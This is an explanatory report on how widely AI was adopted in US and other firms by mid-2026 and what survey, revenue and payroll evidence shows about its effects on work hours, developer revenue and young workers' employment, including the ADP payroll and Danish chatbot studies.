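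The main official record of business adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes was 3.7% in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, and 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", which includes marketing and accounts, and the share was 17.3%. Because the question changed, the 73% increase from September to November is not a reliable measure of growth in adoption.

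The share has grown modestly under the new question. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports that the share did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

AI adoption is higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the survey up to October and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, averaged over six surveys. His chart updates one from September 2025 that appeared to show large companies' use of AI declining. Use by large firms has risen throughout the new series, so the apparent decline did not continue into the following year.

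Survey figures for AI adoption depend heavily on who answers and what counts as adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

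Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with those plans. In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected the rate to reach 22% within six months. It was 19.8% in early May, before the six months had ended.

### How much work AI assists

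Hours worked with AI are a better measure of how deeply it has spread than the number of firms using it, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee tries a chatbot or the whole staff depends on it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask a national sample of workers how many days they used generative AI in the previous week and for how long on those days. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the results.

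| Measure | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Many people use AI every week, but most don't use it for long. A developer's own count of weekly users would show even less about depth of use, since it is unaudited and counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who works with AI all day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations.

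The models improved a great deal over these months, but workers did not report saving more time per hour of use. Reported savings were 39% of AI-assisted hours at the start and 35% at the end. People may have moved on to tasks where AI helps less, or the self-reports may be too rough to show a change. Programmers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly, which is a reason to distrust the size of the reported savings as well as the trend.

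The hours series also helps explain one disagreement between the public and experts. In the LEAP survey, the public's median forecast for the share of hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 10%, and the experts' was 18%. The share will be about 12% in mid-2030 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, or between 17% and 20% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The public's forecast is therefore close to linear growth and the experts' to exponential growth, but less than two years of data is too little to tell which is right.

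### Developers' revenue

Revenue has grown much faster than use. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Such figures come from company statements and press reports, often with unnamed sources, rather than audited accounts. They are usually annualised by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12.

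Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model for a test but can't easily make customers pay for something useless. Revenue growth appears to be accelerating even on a logarithmic scale, though Todd points out that much of this comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic 10×. The example below uses invented companies to show the effect.

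| Year | Company A, growing 3× a year | Company B, growing 10× a year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 3.7× |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 4.9× |
| 3 | 243 | 1,000 | 6.9× |

The two companies' combined revenue grows faster each year, even though neither company's growth speeds up, because Anthropic, the faster-growing one, makes up more of the total. Once Anthropic has most of the revenue, the total can keep growing at 8× or more only if Anthropic's growth stays high. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing 10× a year. He thinks it is unlikely to sustain its pace from the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81×, because there isn't enough computing power.

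At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion, less than 0.03% of the world's economic output. Their revenue can therefore multiply several times before it shows up in economic statistics. If it kept growing 4.7× a year for another three years, it would reach about $3 trillion, or nearly 3% of today's world output.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

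The best-known sign that AI is affecting employment comes from the payroll records of the company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in those records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

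Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

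This change is hard to see in the totals. Employment rose by 6% across the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, and KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) still gave 16% in August 2026. The 13% and 16% figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for events at each firm, so comparing them with 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap widened.

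Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth in firms with records back to 2018, adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

| Allowing for | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed against least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
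| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

With all three allowances, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the remaining gap could be zero. Allowing for education accounts for most of the reduction. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' prospects. Alternatively, AI may do well at the textbook knowledge a degree provides, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

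Their best evidence for AI as a cause comes from how people use it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude tend to hand over whole tasks, and was flat or rising where users mostly work with the model. Higher interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

### Remote work and the class of 2026

Other economists think the timing does not fit AI as the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed. David Deming of Harvard, who helps to run the survey of assisted hours, told NPR that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Few firms used AI even a year later, so it is hard to blame AI for the earliest part of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that jobs exposed to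 AI gained ground during the pandemic, were back near their earlier position by November 2022, and then fell below normal.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff. The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that the rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7%, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. This doesn't directly contradict the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which counted how many young people hold particular kinds of job, not how many graduates lack work.

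In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI on the class of 2026, perhaps the first to graduate after AI had become common at work. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, and compared only summers, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two points higher then than in the rest of the year. The unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek account of the Washington Post's report. In earlier summers since 2022, it ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

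Young graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

Both studies can be right. For example, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a care worker is missing from the payroll count for exposed jobs, but she isn't unemployed. Her loss would show up in her pay or career, if anywhere.

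### Danish firms with and without chatbots

The American studies infer AI's effect from what it could do in each occupation. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked workers whether they used it. Their late 2024 survey covered 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to government records and compared the pay and hours of adopters with those of similar non-adopters, before and after chatbots arrived.

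On average, using chatbots made no difference to earnings or hours, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least up to the end of 2024. The comparison would not detect harm that spread beyond the adopters, for example if a firm without chatbots lost customers to one that had them, or stopped hiring because it expected to need fewer people later.

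The result for pay can't show what would happen to earnings if time savings were much larger. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put average time savings at 3%. Even if employers had passed on two thirds of that as higher pay, earnings would have risen by only 2%, which is about the smallest increase the study can rule out.

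Work changed in ways that pay records don't capture. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied chatbots and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used them daily, compared with 7% where employers did none of these things. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers did at least one of them, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote.

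### Decades, or late and then quickly

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on society will take decades, however fast test scores rise, because people and institutions change slowly. Most of the employment records fit this view. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect from AI on jobs or productivity over three years. A study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations changed about as much in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as in the same period after the arrival of computers and of the internet, according to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025).

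Individual use fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI adoption will take decades. Nearly two in five American workers were using AI every week within four years of ChatGPT's release, which isn't slow by ordinary standards. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that trying a tool is different from reorganising work around it, and the hours data support them by showing that use is shallow. But four years of records are too few to confirm that reorganising work will take decades.

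Others expect the effects to come late and then quickly. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend money and time on training and reorganisation, see little benefit, and gain afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces were in the low part of such a curve. In the weak-link model, the rise would be more sudden, because gains stay capped while one stage still depends on people, and the cap disappears once AI can do that stage too.

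Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.1% in June 2026, so no such surge had begun, but the forecast period runs until 2030. According to Fairlie and Wu, Sam Altman said he had expected more displacement by now. The growing gap for young workers is the closest thing to an early warning, but it grew gradually, from 15% to 19% in 11 months. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years.

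Neither view easily explains revenue. Sales growing 3.2× and then 4.7× a year are hard to reconcile with slow diffusion, but they have come well before the effects buyers are paying for, so revenue is not a late measure either. A few heavy users, such as software companies, may account for most of the spending. Firms may also be buying AI in the hope of later gains, as they bought computers for years before productivity statistics improved. If those gains don't come, revenue could fall even if AI systems remain as capable as before.

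Anyone who expected jobs to change slowly has been about right up to mid-2026, but spending on AI has grown quickly.

### Why forecasts about society are hard to score

Even for a simple quantity from an official survey, whether a forecast was too high or too low can depend on the wording of the question. Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that 15% of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2025. That was too high compared with the last figure from the Census Bureau's old question (10%), but too low compared with the first figure from its new one (17.3%).

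Predictions about effects are harder still because, unlike test scores, they require an estimate of what would have happened without AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment is 19% below where it would have been, they base that estimate on a comparison group, and a critic who chose another group or starting date would get a different answer. Fairlie and Wu had the same trouble choosing a base year, because the pandemic had disrupted the years that would normally be used.

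The data also arrive late. The Danish study came out in March 2026, but its records stop in December 2024, so they predate the coding agents that Demirer and colleagues found to have the largest effects. By the time a similar study can cover 2026, AI developers will probably have replaced the models that people used that year.

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking about quantities that a regular survey reports, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI. But that share doesn't measure AI's economic effects. It could double without any change in pay, employment or output, or stay flat while a few firms replaced whole departments with AI.
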